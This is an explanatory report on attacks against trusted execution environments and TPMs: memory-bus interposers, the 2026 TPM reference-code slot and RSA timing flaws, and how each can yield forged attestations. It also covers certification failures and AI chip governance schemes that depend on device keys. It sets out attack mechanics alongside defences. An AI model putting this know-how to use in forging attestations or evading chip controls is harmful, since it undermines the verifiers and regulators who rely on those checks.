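Intel and AMD do not dispute the results but maintain that their TEEs were never meant to withstand an attacker with an interposer. Intel points out that it wrote in a 2021 publication that AES-XTS gives some confidentiality against a physical attacker but no protection against tampering or replay. It therefore did not plan to add WireTap or Battering RAM to the public list of security flaws, and it said in October that TEE.fail did not change its position. AMD's short bulletin *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no countermeasures because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP.

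Nvidia seems to have published no comparable bulletin on TEE.fail. Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, reports that all three companies promise to protect data even if an attacker has full control of the server's operating system. That promise covers software attacks but does not address an attacker who can also reach the hardware.

Chuang and colleagues reply that this threat model no longer fits how people use the products. Intel and AMD designed their server TEEs for data centres and left physical security to the operator, but many customers choose a TEE because they do not want to trust the operator. Some blockchain networks admit any server that presents a valid attestation, wherever it is and whoever owns it. Their developers often dismissed physical attacks as laboratory work requiring expensive equipment, but the equipment for this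 attack costs under $1,000.

Intel published the limitation four years before the attacks, and customers of a large cloud provider still benefit from guarded buildings and from staff who have little reason to attack one tenant. But the status "UpToDate" doesn't show where a server is or who can open it, so a verifier that receives only the quote cannot distinguish a server in a locked data centre from one in a hobbyist's workshop. If the attestation is supposed to keep the server's owner honest, as it would be in a check on exported or licensed AI chips, the most important attacker is the one Intel excluded, someone with physical access to the server.

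### Why TCB recovery does not repair this flaw

After Foreshadow and SGAxe, Intel could correct the microcode and give each processor new keys. It cannot do the same for TEE.fail, since Intel has told the researchers that no microcode update can change the memory encryption in its current processors. A server could receive a new PCK, but its owner could extract that one in the same way. Intel's list of recoveries up to February 2026 includes none for TEE.fail, and no fix for processors already in use seems to have been announced by December 2026.

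Fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors can add a cryptographic check to memory that detects some tampering. Intel recommends it against attacks like Battering RAM, which redirect memory accesses. The check can't detect WireTap or TEE.fail because they only observe memory traffic.

A lasting remedy would be encryption that gives a different result each time, even when the same data is written to the same address. The older SGX did this for a small amount of memory. Chuang and colleagues consider doing it for a terabyte an open research problem and expect attacks on the memory connection to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

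### Revoking a stolen PCK

Each server's PCK has its own certificate, so Intel can still revoke one server's key without affecting other servers. For TEE.fail, the researchers ran an automated service that produced fake attestations with a genuine Intel key. On 9 November 2025, twelve days after the disclosure, Intel updated its revocation lists so that verifiers would reject these attestations.

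The revocation works only for verifiers that have downloaded the new list. The verification program that the researchers supplied with their service used a stored copy of the old list and continued to accept the fakes. Verifiers normally store copies because Intel does not allow production systems to fetch the data for every check. The data expires after 30 days, but a verifier can be set to ignore the expiry date.

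Intel also has to know which key to revoke. It knew which key the public service used, but a thief who used a key sparingly would give Intel no reason to look for it. On Intel's support forum, a user named Elod pointed out that someone could extract the PCK from a processor, sell the processor, and use the key months or years later (*How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*). Elod asked how an owner could restore trust in such a machine, and whether locking it away after an inspection would help. The forum shows no reply.

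Locking the server away would prevent further thefts, but verifiers would keep accepting a Provisioning Certification Key (PCK) that had already been stolen until Intel revoked its certificate. Resetting and re-registering the server might give it new keys but would not invalidate the stolen one.

### Checking where the server is

The chips can't be repaired, so the changes so far have come mainly from their users. WireTap recommends that networks require further permission before admitting an operator as a trusted member. Intel says that anyone relying on an attestation should know how well the server is physically protected, and that owners can show which servers they control by identifying the certificates they hold.

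According to Chuang and colleagues, several blockchain projects are now introducing two checks on a server's location. One tests whether the server is in a known cloud data centre. The other is stricter and accepts only processors on a list of machines known to be in secure places, so a PCK stolen from any other processor is useless, even if its status is good.

*Proof of Cloud (2025)* proposes carrying out the first check with a TPM. The cloud provider certifies the EK of its server's TPM, or of a virtual TPM that it runs in software. The verifier then requests a TDX quote and a TPM quote, and compares the measurements that appear in both. An attacker who can forge only the TDX quote would still need a matching quote from the provider's TPM. The paper describes a prototype built on Google's cloud.

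These checks make the attack harder by requiring customers to trust an operator again, which many had hoped to avoid. The list of approved processors is only as reliable as the people who inspect the buildings. The TPM check depends on the cloud provider's certificates, a second set of attestation keys, and the TPM's own code, in which researchers found new flaws in 2026.

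## The 2026 flaws in the TPM reference code

The Trusted Computing Group publishes reference code with its TPM 2.0 specification, which manufacturers can build into their products. On 11 August 2026, the group disclosed two flaws in that code. Intel employees had found them, and they were in every revision up to 184, which dates from 2025. Each flaw lets an attacker get a genuine certificate for an AK that no TPM protects.

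The slot flaw (VRT0010, or CVE-2026-6726) makes a TPM falsely confirm that it holds a key. The decryption flaw (VRT0011, or CVE-2026-6727) lets an attacker read data encrypted to a TPM's RSA key by timing the TPM's replies. Neither flaw reveals the EK, but an attacker can forge attestations without it. When a CA enrols an AK, it encrypts a challenge to the EK and treats the correct answer as proof that the AK is in the same TPM. An attacker can get the CA to certify their own key by using the decryption flaw to read the challenge, or the slot flaw to make the TPM decrypt it for an AK held elsewhere.

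### A leftover name in the TPM's memory

A TPM holds the keys it is using in a few memory slots and identifies each key by a name, a hash of the key's public data. A program can also load just the public half of a key from outside the TPM, for example to check a signature. The TPM must never certify such an external key, because it does not hold the private half.

The same slots also hold unfinished hashes. If a file is too long for one command, a program sends it in pieces and the TPM keeps the intermediate result in a slot. According to the Trusted Computing Group, the reference code did not clear the old contents before reusing a slot, so an external key's name could remain there alongside an unfinished hash. The code also failed to check that a slot contained a key before certifying it, so it treated the leftover name as the name of a key inside the TPM.

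An attacker can therefore make a key pair in ordinary software and have the TPM vouch for it during enrolment. The error also affects the command for certifying one TPM key with another. The Trusted Computing Group warns of false certificates for AKs and for keys that identify a device or authenticate encrypted network connections. The attack requires no timing measurements and does not depend on whether the EK uses RSA or elliptic curves.

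### Reading a challenge from the time a TPM takes

Before encrypting a message with RSA, the sender pads it using a method called OAEP, which mixes the message with random data and puts a zero byte in front. The padded message is treated as a number m, and with a 2048-bit key, the zero byte keeps m below 2^2040. The sender computes c = m^e mod N, and the TPM, which holds the private key, recovers m = c^d mod N. The TPM then checks the padding and rejects the message if the padding is wrong.

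In the reference code, the time this check takes depends on the decrypted number. An attacker who measures that time can tell whether the number is below the limit, even though the TPM rejects the message. James Manger showed in 2001 how to recover a whole message from such results.

The method works because an attacker can change an RSA message in a predictable way without being able to read it. Multiplying c by f^e multiplies the hidden number by f:

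(c × f^e)^d = fm mod N

Suppose the limit is 64, the hidden number is 37 and N is much larger than either. The attacker doubles the hidden number and sends the result to the TPM, which decrypts it to 74. The timing shows that this is not below 64, so the original number is at least 32, which halves the range. Each further multiple gives the attacker about one more bit, so recovering a message encrypted to a 2048-bit key takes around 2,048 decryptions.

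TPM-Fail used timing to recover a signing key, which the attacker could then use indefinitely. The decryption flaw reveals only one message at a time, so the attacker has to repeat the attack for every new challenge, but decrypting a single challenge is enough to get a false AK certified.

Attackers can read other messages in the same way. If a company encrypts a private key to a TPM in order to import it, the attacker can recover the key. Programs also send secrets to the TPM to protect their communication with it, and an attacker who reads one of these secrets can interfere with that communication.

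### The access an attacker needs

Both attacks require privileged access to the TPM's command interface, according to CERT/CC's *TCG TPM 2.0 reference code found vulnerable to information leakage* (2026). A criminal would first need to take control of the computer, but its owner usually has this access already and can carry out either attack without opening the case or buying equipment. Once the CA has certified the false AK, the attacker can use it on any other machine.

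The Trusted Computing Group scores the slot flaw 8.5 out of 10 and the decryption flaw 8.3 on the CVSS 4.0 severity scale. Intel (2026) scores the slot flaw 6.8 in its own products because it counts no loss of confidentiality. The lower score makes little difference to a verifier, which needs attestations to be genuine rather than secret.

The summary in AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* could mislead administrators. It describes a memory-reading flaw that ordinary programs can exploit, using the same words as AMD's *TPM Reference Implementation*, which describes a different flaw from 2025. The detailed entries further down describe the 2026 flaws correctly, including that an attacker needs elevated privileges.

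Neither attack seems to have been publicly demonstrated on a product. Vendors could check their TPMs with test programs that have not been released. exploitDog's *CVE-2026-6726* (2026), a copy of Microsoft's entry for the slot flaw, lists no known exploitation and rates exploitation as less likely. This is weak evidence that nobody has used the flaw, since an attacker who owns the computer has no reason to report it and the resulting certificate is genuine.

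### How shared code spreads a flaw

ROCA and EUCLEAK came from one company's library, so they affected only products with that company's code. But competing manufacturers use the TPM reference code, and each has to correct its own copy. After two earlier flaws in the code became public in 2023, the security company Quarkslab warned in *Two major vulnerabilities found in the TPM2.0* that such errors are likely to spread to many vendors' products and are hard to fix in an orderly way. Another flaw followed in June 2025, and both AMD and Intel had to update their fTPMs.

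STMicroelectronics (ST) TPMs did not have the 2025 flaw because they do not rely on the reference code, as the company explained in *Inapplicability of TCGVRT0009 to STSAFE-TPM products*. But ten of its older products have the decryption flaw, apparently because ST made the same mistake in its own code, 25 years after Manger's paper.

Fixes to the TPM code spread less easily than the code itself. The open-source software TPM libtpms was not vulnerable to the slot flaw in 2026 because its developers had already fixed it under CVE-2021-3746, but the official reference code still had the flaw in 2025. Normal builds of libtpms also avoid the decryption flaw because they use OpenSSL for RSA instead of the reference routine. In a future version of the reference code, the Trusted Computing Group may leave all cryptographic operations to an outside library.

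### Which vendors were affected

CERT/CC began notifying vendors on 20 April 2026, almost four months before the announcement. The table combines its list with the vendors' own notices.

| Vendor | Slot flaw | Decryption flaw | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD (fTPM) | Affected | Affected | Firmware sent to computer manufacturers between 8 May and 19 August |
| Intel | Affected | Affected | Advisories in August, with new firmware for the slot flaw |
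| ST | Not affected | Ten older products affected, newer ST33K chips not | New firmware for two products, workarounds for the other eight |
| Microsoft | Affected | Unknown | Windows updates for the slot flaw on 11 August |
| libtpms | Not affected | Not affected in normal builds | Patch for unusual builds |
| Absolute Software, Ampere, Meta | Not affected | Not affected | None needed |
| Infineon, Nuvoton, Google, Nvidia, Amazon | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

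CERT/CC listed 31 of the 37 vendors as "unknown", meaning that it had no clear answer by 12 August. They included Infineon and Nuvoton, two of the main makers of separate TPM chips. CERT/CC also listed ST as unknown, although ST's notices are dated 10 August, so a vendor with this label may already have issued a notice.

AMD's dates show when computer manufacturers received the firmware, and owners then had to wait for a BIOS update. Some newer AMD processors also contain Pluton, a security processor designed by Microsoft that can act as the TPM. For several of these, AMD released the fTPM fix in May or June but the Pluton fix only in late July or August. Microsoft's *KB5123273* describes a separate Windows update for some computers that use Pluton as their TPM.

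Intel's notice on the slot flaw covers products from its 8th-generation Core processors to the Core Ultra Series 2, as well as several server platforms. Intel addresses the decryption flaw in a separate notice, according to the server maker Thomas-Krenn's *Safety Information on Intel Products 2026.3 IPU*.

In *Inapplicability statement of TCGVRT0010 for STSAFE-TPM products* (2026), ST denied that any of its TPMs has the slot flaw. ST offers no new firmware for eight of the ten products with the decryption flaw, so owners of those chips depend on the people who run the verifiers to protect them.

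### Comparing two names during enrolment

A CA can protect itself against the slot flaw without waiting for new firmware. The Trusted Computing Group recommends its 2025 protocol, in which the CA encrypts a temporary key to the EK and the TPM uses that key to authenticate a statement about the AK. The usual enrolment procedure is not enough, because the CA gets back only the secret from its challenge, which does not show where the AK is.

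The statement contains the AK's ordinary name and its qualified name, which also depends on the keys above the AK in the TPM's hierarchy, where each key protects those below it. An external key has no place in the hierarchy, so its two names are the same. The CA should therefore reject any AK whose names match. A TPM without the slot flaw never produces a statement with matching names. The CA also has to check that neither name is empty and that both have the same length and use the same hash function.

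The comparison does not work if the key that signs the statement uses ECDAA, the anonymous form of attestation, because the qualified name is then always empty. The CA can instead use a different command that requires a record made when the TPM created the AK, and an external key has no valid record. This command is also safe with other kinds of key, but only if someone kept the record. If the EK itself can sign, as on some servers and routers, it can sign the statement directly, without a temporary key.

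The same protocol can help a CA find false AKs that it has already certified. A false AK has no fingerprint like a ROCA key's, so the CA can't identify one by examining its certificate. But the CA can ask a device to repeat the protocol with its existing AK, and revoke the certificate if the device fails.

Once a TPM has new firmware, a CA that can't change its protocol has the simpler option of changing the label on its challenges. The label is normally "IDENTITY", but repaired TPMs also accept "IDENTITY2". The CA looks up the factory firmware version in the EK certificate and uses the new label if that version had the slot flaw. A correct answer is then evidence that the TPM has been repaired. The computer's own software does not have to change, but devices with unrepaired TPMs can no longer enrol.

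### Moving from RSA to elliptic-curve endorsement keys

None of these measures is enough against the decryption flaw. If the EK is an RSA key in an unpatched TPM, the attacker can read the temporary key on its way into the chip and use it to authenticate a false statement with two different names. The attacker can also read a challenge with the new label, because the label does not affect the timing leak.

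The decryption flaw affects only RSA keys, so the Trusted Computing Group advises verifiers to plan to stop trusting RSA EKs in general and use elliptic-curve EKs instead. Its specification for PCs has required TPMs to support elliptic curves since 2015, and to have a certificate for an elliptic-curve EK since 2020. Many computers can therefore switch without new hardware or a visit from a technician.

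For older TPMs without such a certificate, the CA can use the RSA EK one last time to vouch for a new elliptic-curve EK. The Trusted Computing Group calls this a leap of faith, because an attacker who exploits the decryption flaw at that moment can substitute a false key. The risk is much smaller if a company's IT department makes the switch itself while installing the new firmware.

After EUCLEAK, Yubico recommended RSA for signing keys, so neither RSA nor elliptic-curve cryptography is safer in every chip. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-6923* describes a flaw in Nuvoton TPMs that reveals a key used for ECDH, the elliptic-curve method a TPM uses to decrypt challenges with its EK. The attack requires physical access and high privileges, so it is a smaller risk for a company checking its employees' laptops than for a verifier that distrusts the device's owner.

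### Setting a deadline for the answer

Where RSA EKs have to stay in use, a CA can limit the time for answering a challenge. Each challenge contains a new random secret, so the attacker can't start work in advance. The Trusted Computing Group gives an example in which the fastest vulnerable TPM takes 100 milliseconds for an RSA decryption and the CA allows 100 seconds:

100 seconds / 0.1 seconds = 1,000 decryptions

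At about one bit per decryption, the attacker learns about 1,000 of the 2,048 bits in the padded message. OAEP scrambles the message so that the secret is unreadable until every bit is known, and the more than 1,000 missing bits are far too many to guess. A full attack would take about 205 seconds, while an honest TPM needs only one decryption, which takes a tenth of a second.

If some honest devices need longer to reply, the CA can send several challenges at once and require an answer to all of them. A TPM usually handles one command at a time, so with ten challenges the attacker needs about 34 minutes to make the roughly 20,480 decryptions required. The honest TPM still needs only a second.

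STMicroelectronics' *Applicability of security vulnerability TCG VRT0011 on STSAFE-TPM products* (2026) puts the average attack on a 2048-bit key at around two hours. At one decryption per bit, that is about 3.5 seconds per decryption. This may be because the chips are slow or because noisy timing forces the attacker to repeat measurements. A CA that accepts only these chips can set a deadline much longer than 100 seconds, but one that accepts many kinds of TPM has to base its deadline on the fastest vulnerable model.

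A deadline protects only messages that need a prompt answer. An attacker who has copied an encrypted private key meant for import into the TPM has no time limit for decrypting it. ST therefore recommends replacing such imported keys after the firmware update, along with every AK that a CA certified through an RSA EK.

### Proving that a TPM has new firmware

A CA that wants to accept only repaired TPMs must rely on the firmware version that a possibly faulty TPM reports. In the protocol with the temporary key, an attacker can falsify this version with the decryption flaw if the EK is an RSA key, but not with the slot flaw.

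Firmware-limited keys, which the Trusted Computing Group specified in revision 184 of TPM 2.0 in March 2025, solve this problem because the EK changes with the firmware.

When a TPM's owner replaces vulnerable firmware A with repaired firmware B, the EK changes from EK-A to EK-B, and the bootloader issues a certificate that links EK-B to the new version. The CA then encrypts its challenges only to EK-B. SecurityInfoWatch's *New TPM specification redefines firmware security for connected devices* explains that a TPM still running firmware A has no access to EK-B. It therefore can't decrypt the challenge, and timing the TPM's operations reveals nothing about the contents. Intel's TCB recovery gives server processors new keys in a similar way.

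Revision 184 contained both of the 2026 flaws, so a TPM can have firmware-limited keys and still be vulnerable. But such a TPM can prove after an update that it has been repaired.

### Returning to the old firmware

A dishonest owner could install the repaired firmware, pass the CA's check, reinstall the old version and then enrol a false AK. A firmware-limited EK prevents this if the CA checks the version at each enrolment, because reinstalling the old firmware brings back the old EK, which the CA no longer accepts.

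For other TPMs, protection depends on whether the manufacturer blocks downgrades, which varies. Some of the BIOS updates that AMD's partners released to fix the 2025 flaw could not be reversed, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD partners roll out new BIOS updates to patch TPM vulnerability*. An irreversible update prevents this kind of cheating, but the owner can't go back if the new version causes other problems.

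A CA that can't tell which TPMs block downgrades therefore has to keep repeating its checks. A record of each TPM's firmware version makes it easier to find the vulnerable devices when someone discovers the next flaw, though the CA can protect itself without that record.

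## Why certified chips had these flaws

A CA can reject a TPM with old firmware, but it can't inspect the code in any version, so like most buyers of secure chips, it has to rely on someone else's evaluation. Infineon's and ST's chips had passed evaluations under Common Criteria, an international scheme in which licensed laboratories check security products against stated requirements. Devices with these chips had also passed validation under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic products.

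### What the laboratories examine

A Common Criteria evaluation starts from the security target, a document in which the vendor states which parts of the product the laboratory will examine and which requirements they must meet. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) describes the usual steps. The vendor submits evidence that the product meets the target, and a private laboratory checks the evidence, tests the product and looks for vulnerabilities. A national body, such as Germany's BSI or France's ANSSI, then issues the certificate. For common types of product, including TPMs, a protection profile provides a standard set of requirements.

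An evaluation is easier to pass when its scope is narrow. For example, *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) describes a certified network camera whose evaluation assumed that no attacker could connect a malicious device to the camera's local network.

The Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) runs from 1 to 7 and describes how closely the laboratory examined the product. From EAL 4 upwards, the vendor has to give the laboratory source code. A plus sign after the level means the evaluation included some requirements beyond that level. A separate scale, AVA_VAN, runs from 1 to 5 and describes how capable an attacker the product has to withstand. Evaluators rate an attack by adding up points for the time, skill, equipment and inside knowledge it takes. At level 5, the product has to resist even attacks with a high score.

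FIPS 140 has four levels and a more fixed list of tests. FIPS 140-2, the version in force at the time of ROCA and TPM-Fail, stated that it had no testable requirements for timing or power analysis, so a validation gave little assurance against such attacks. According to Nemec and colleagues, it did require that, for each prime p, p − 1 and p + 1 each have a factor of at least 101 bits, which helps against certain factoring methods. But a prime can satisfy this rule and still come from a set that is far too small.

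The vendor pays the laboratory for the evaluation, which takes months or years and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Janovsky and colleagues see a conflict of interest, because the laboratory has a financial reason to pass products that should fail. There is no public evidence that this happened with Infineon's or ST's chips, but outsiders would find it hard to tell because the laboratory's methods, tools and detailed results are confidential. They can read the certificate, a summary report and usually a version of the security target.

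### Infineon's RSA library

BSI certified an Infineon chip with the flawed RSA library in 2012 and again in 2015. Nemec and colleagues mention devices certified at EAL 5+, but the second certification report (BSI, 2015) lists the chip and library at EAL 6+, with AVA_VAN level 5. Infineon commissioned the evaluation, and the laboratory TÜV Informationstechnik carried it out.

Nemec and colleagues write that Infineon supplied the library for certification only as object files, which contain machine code without the source. They cite the 2015 report, but that report also lists a requirement called ADV_IMP.2, under which the vendor must give the laboratory the source code and show how all of it corresponds to the design. It was more likely customers who received the library as object files. If so, the laboratory could read the formula for the primes in the source code, while the researchers had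 to work it out from exported keys.

Key generation was also within the scope of the evaluation. Infineon states that BSI certified its method, Fast Prime, as part of the library, and that nobody found a mathematical weakness during certification. It is not publicly known whether the laboratory tested the primes for structure. The test would have been easy, because every Infineon prime leaves a remainder of 1 or 10 when divided by 11. An ordinary large prime has a 1 in 5 chance of doing so, and the chance that 20 ordinary primes all do is about 1 in 95 trillion. Checking the remainders of 20 exported primes would therefore have exposed the pattern.

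In *ROCA: Blaming Infineon Is the Easy Way Out* (2017), the security company RSA argued that Infineon had probably been diligent and that the flaw was subtle. This defense is fair for the factoring attack, which took considerable ingenuity. It is less convincing for the loss of randomness, because an evaluator could have calculated that directly from the formula.

Bernstein and Lange asked whether BSI had never requested a justification for the method or had missed an error in the one it received. They reported that the journalist Hanno Böck had apparently received no answer to his questions to BSI. Infineon says it began using Fast Prime around 2010 after thorough reviews, but there seems to have been no public review. The 2015 evaluation reused some results from 2012, so the laboratory may not have examined key generation again.

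### ST's TPM

ST's chip had an EAL 4+ certificate from ANSSI and a FIPS 140-2 validation at level 2. Moghimi and colleagues point out that its protection profile, which the Trusted Computing Group wrote for TPMs, explicitly requires resistance to timing attacks. The leak was therefore within the scope of the evaluation, and at EAL 4 the laboratory should have had the source code.

The laboratory could also have found the leak without reading any code, by loading a known private key and comparing each signature's nonce with its signing time, as Moghimi and colleagues did. It is not public whether the laboratory tried a similar test with too few signatures or never timed this operation.

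### Infineon's elliptic-curve code

The EUCLEAK flaw survived far more scrutiny. Roche breaks down NinjaLab's count of about 80 evaluations by chip family, named here by the manufacturing process in nanometres:

| Chip family | Chip models | Certification reports | Reports on later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm (SLE 78) | 11 | 41 | 19 |
| 65 nm | 3 | 19 | 7 |
| 40 nm | 4 | 16 | 1 |
| 28 nm | 1 | 1 | 0 |

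The TPMs had passed at AVA_VAN level 4 and the other products at level 5. Re-certifications can reuse earlier results, as the 2015 evaluation of the RSA library did, so the same code was not examined from scratch 80 times.

The evaluation again covered the leaking step, since a chip certified at these levels has to protect its keys from someone who measures its emissions. Roche says that the laboratories have access to the source code. They could therefore see that the library inverted each nonce with the extended Euclidean algorithm, whose running time varies with its input. NinjaLab turned its attention to the inversion after noticing, from outside the chip, that its duration varied.

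The evaluators may have accepted this because nobody, to Roche's knowledge, had yet shown a side-channel attack on this form of the algorithm. Roche quotes a 2020 paper by other researchers that described it as safe for that reason, but also called its resistance an open problem. The library also masked the nonce, so an evaluator would have found a countermeasure in place. But an evaluator with the source code could have seen that the mask was too short.

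Infineon later offered NinjaLab a TPM with the corrected library. Roche declined to test it because confirming the fix without source code would have been difficult, and he left the testing to the licensed laboratories.

### What happened to the certificates

The terms of the 2015 certificate require its owner to tell BSI immediately about any vulnerability found later. The researchers told Infineon about ROCA in February 2017. According to sec-certs, BSI issued a new certificate for the same chip on 5 September 2017, the day Estonia told the public about its cards. The title of the new report, BSI (2017), still includes the flawed library version, 1.02.013.

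There may be a good reason for this. The library's encryption and signing functions were sound, and Infineon says that developers could choose a slower method of key generation instead of Fast Prime. A certificate could therefore cover the old library but exclude its flawed function, though a buyer cannot tell from the title whether this one did. The next two reports, BSI (2018) and BSI (2020), list the old version and a newer one, 2.07.003, as alternatives. After EUCLEAK, BSI again issued a certificate that lists both corrected and vulnerable library versions.

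BSI does not appear to have withdrawn the earlier certificates because of ROCA. The 2012 certificate remained valid until September 2019, according to sec-certs' *Comparing certificates*, and the September 2017 one ran for its full five years. BSI worked with Infineon on a replacement for the flawed function, and the replacement then went through certification.

NinjaLab told BSI and ANSSI about EUCLEAK in April 2024 and discussed the details with them that summer, before BSI certified the repaired TPMs. There seems to be no public account of what ANSSI did about ST's certificate after TPM-Fail, or of any change in test methods after the three cases.

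Certificates rarely seem to be withdrawn early because of a known flaw. Among more than 5,300 Common Criteria certificates, Janovsky and colleagues found 43 that were valid for less than a year, and only two of these had a publicly listed vulnerability. The scheme does not publish why a certificate ends, so they could not tell which of the 43 had been withdrawn.

### Tracing a flaw through certified products

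A certified identity card often contains a certified chip, which runs a certified library. The documents for each product refer to those for its components, and Janovsky and colleagues built software that follows these references. For ROCA, it linked 16 certificates directly to the flaw and found another 119 that refer to those 16. A search for the library's version number on the official website returned only 32 certificates. For TPM-Fail, the software helped identify six certificates with vulnerable firmware, while the original paper had named one.

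These numbers count products that may be vulnerable, not confirmed cases. One product may reference another without depending on it, and a card can contain the flawed library without using the faulty function. The group examined the references further in *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024).

The Estonian case shows that references between certificates are not enough to find every affected product. The Austrian warning of June 2017 named two smartcard products and a company that had built them on Infineon's chips, but it did not name Infineon. Janovsky and colleagues started from those two products and found the certificates of their chips, then more than 100 other certificates that referred to those. This search did not find the Estonian card, because it used a different chip with the same library. An expert could have found the card by searching for every chip with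 that library version, but only after realising that the library was at fault. This helps explain why the Estonian authorities dismissed the warning.

Even a sound component can end up in an unsafe product. In 2019, researchers found a timing leak similar to TPM-Fail in a certified smartcard called Athena IDProtect. According to its documentation, the card's cryptographic library had two sets of elliptic-curve functions, a secure set and a fast set that lacked protection against certain side channels. The card's developers had probably used the fast set by mistake. The library's evaluation had covered the difference, but the card's evaluation evidently missed it.

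### Whether certification makes attacks harder

Supporters of certification can argue that it checks a chip against defined threats and makes attacks harder, but was never meant to prove the chip secure. BSI's report gives no warranty and confirms the chip's resistance only at the date of certification.

Some statistical evidence supports this view. Janovsky and colleagues compared the assurance levels (EALs) of certified products with their known vulnerabilities. Higher levels had almost no connection with the number of flaws but a moderate one with lower average severity (a correlation of −0.28, where 0 would mean no connection and −1 a perfect inverse one). However, the analysis excluded smartcards because their makers rarely report flaws to the public database, so it reveals little about secure chips. The researchers could link only two flaws to certified smartcards, ROCA and the one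 in Google's Titan token.

ROCA is the clearest failure because an attacker needed no access to the certified chip, and free software on a laptop would have generated a stronger key. TPM-Fail was a type of threat that the protection profile had defined. The attack took longer on ST's chip than on Intel's fTPM, but still only 80 minutes.

The argument is strongest for EUCLEAK. NinjaLab needed physical access and about two years, with long pauses, to develop the attack. Its basic equipment cost about €10,000, and a better oscilloscope, which Roche thinks was unnecessary, added €30,000. Few thieves would put that much effort into one login token. But AVA_VAN level 5 is supposed to cover skilled attackers with good equipment, so the chip still lacked the resistance it was certified to have.

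### Open code and repeated evaluation

Nemec and colleagues object that the rating system rewards secrecy. If a design is hard to obtain, an attack on the chip scores more points and the chip counts as more resistant. Secrecy may stop some attackers, but it also delays honest researchers, and more flawed devices reach customers in the meantime. Nemec and colleagues suggest that certification bodies favour open designs and code instead. This would probably have helped with ROCA, because a cryptographer reading the formula could have recognised how few primes it produces.

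However, publishing code does not guarantee that anyone will examine it. The TPM reference code was public, and it still contained both of the 2026 flaws in 2025. Open code would help most if certification also included paying someone to examine it and publish the results.

Moghimi and colleagues call for a continuously evolving evaluation process. BSI already limits certificates to five years and recommends a new assessment every year for some uses, but the vendor has to apply for one. Infineon's long list of certificates suggests that more frequent evaluations would achieve little if laboratories kept checking the same things. Janovsky and colleagues note that the same laboratory usually does the re-evaluation because the earlier work is confidential. They recommend using automated tests that others can repeat and publishing the reports in which vendors assess the effect of a flaw or a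 change.

Janovsky and colleagues studied 25 updates to certified products that had known vulnerabilities. One update came three years after certification and fixed three flaws that were public before the product was certified. In several others, vulnerabilities were dismissed as out of scope, and the reasons appeared only in an unpublished report.

Nemec and colleagues also suggest having two independent implementations generate each key together, to reduce reliance on any single evaluation. Parsovs had proposed a version for identity cards in 2014, in which the manufacturer and the cardholder each contribute half of a 4096-bit RSA key, so a flaw in one half would not be enough to break the key. Such methods require changes to existing software and protocols, and some are too slow for a smartcard.

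More evaluation could also delay fixes, because a certificate applies only to the exact version that the laboratory examined. Infineon had a working fix for EUCLEAK by July 2024, but BSI did not certify the fixed TPMs until October. Customers who are allowed to buy only certified products have to wait for the new certificate or keep using the vulnerable version.

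## What AI chip governance asks of device keys

Companies train the most capable AI models on tens of thousands of specialised chips, which only a few firms make. Several proposals since 2024 would use the chips to show where they are or what their owners do with them. Most of these schemes depend on a secret key in each chip. This key needs more protection than one in an ordinary laptop, because the chip's owner may be the attacker.

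### Location checks, reports of work and licences

Two American research organisations set out early plans for AI chip governance in January 2024. Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed chips that need a licence to keep working. *Secure, Governable Chips*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), distinguishes between verification, in which a chip's user proves a claim about a training run, and operating licences, which the user has to renew. CNAS saw export controls as the most promising early use, since smugglers were already getting restricted chips into China.

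*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains how a chip could prove its location. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs a reply with its private key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the challenge being sent, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. An owner can delay the reply, but a regulator can treat a slow chip as if it were in a forbidden place.

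An owner who copies the key can defeat this check by having a second device near the server answer the challenges while the chip runs in another country. O'Gara and colleagues therefore say that the method needs "private keys which cannot be read by chip owners", and they list protecting those keys as an open research question.

Reports of computing work also depend on the chip's key. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose adding a small processor to each AI chip. It would monitor the chip's work and sign a certificate that the work followed an agreed rule, such as a limit on the amount of computation. The developer would not have to reveal the model. Their design requirements include that nobody can falsify these claims "using a stolen key".

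In this design, a sealed enclosure protects both processors. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the enclosure would detect a break-in and wipe the private key, and it could also destroy the chip. This would help against an attack like EUCLEAK, in which the attacker opens the device, but not against ROCA, which needs only the public key, or against a timing attack through the chip's normal connections.

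A stolen key could also affect other chips. Petrie and Aarne want the chips in a cluster to encrypt their traffic and each chip to send its encryption key to the chips it communicates with. An attacker who controls one chip could then read or forge messages from every chip whose key that chip holds. As a partial remedy, they suggest that each chip occasionally use its private key to sign a summary of what it has sent.

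A chip doesn't need a secret key to check a licence. The issuer, which could be the manufacturer or a regulator, signs each licence with its private key. The chip checks the signature with the issuer's public key, which it keeps in memory that the owner can't change. Each licence contains the ID of one chip and a serial number, so the owner can't use it twice or on another chip. An owner who extracts a secret key from the chip still can't make a licence, but anyone who obtains the issuer's private key can make licences for every chip.

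Petrie and Aarne suggest combining the two approaches, so that the issuer renews a licence only after receiving evidence of permitted use. The chip's key then matters again, because an owner who has it can sign a false report and receive a genuine licence.

An owner can also attack the licence check itself. James Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a licence check that manufacturers could add to existing chips with a firmware update. Petrie and Aarne warn that on some devices, a precisely timed change in voltage can make the chip accept firmware that the manufacturer never signed. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting thousands of small security blocks in each chip, each checking the licence separately, so that disabling one achieves little. A forged licence with a valid issuer signature would still pass every check.

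### US legislation and Nvidia's software in late 2026

The US Congress is close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on 3 December 2026 the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

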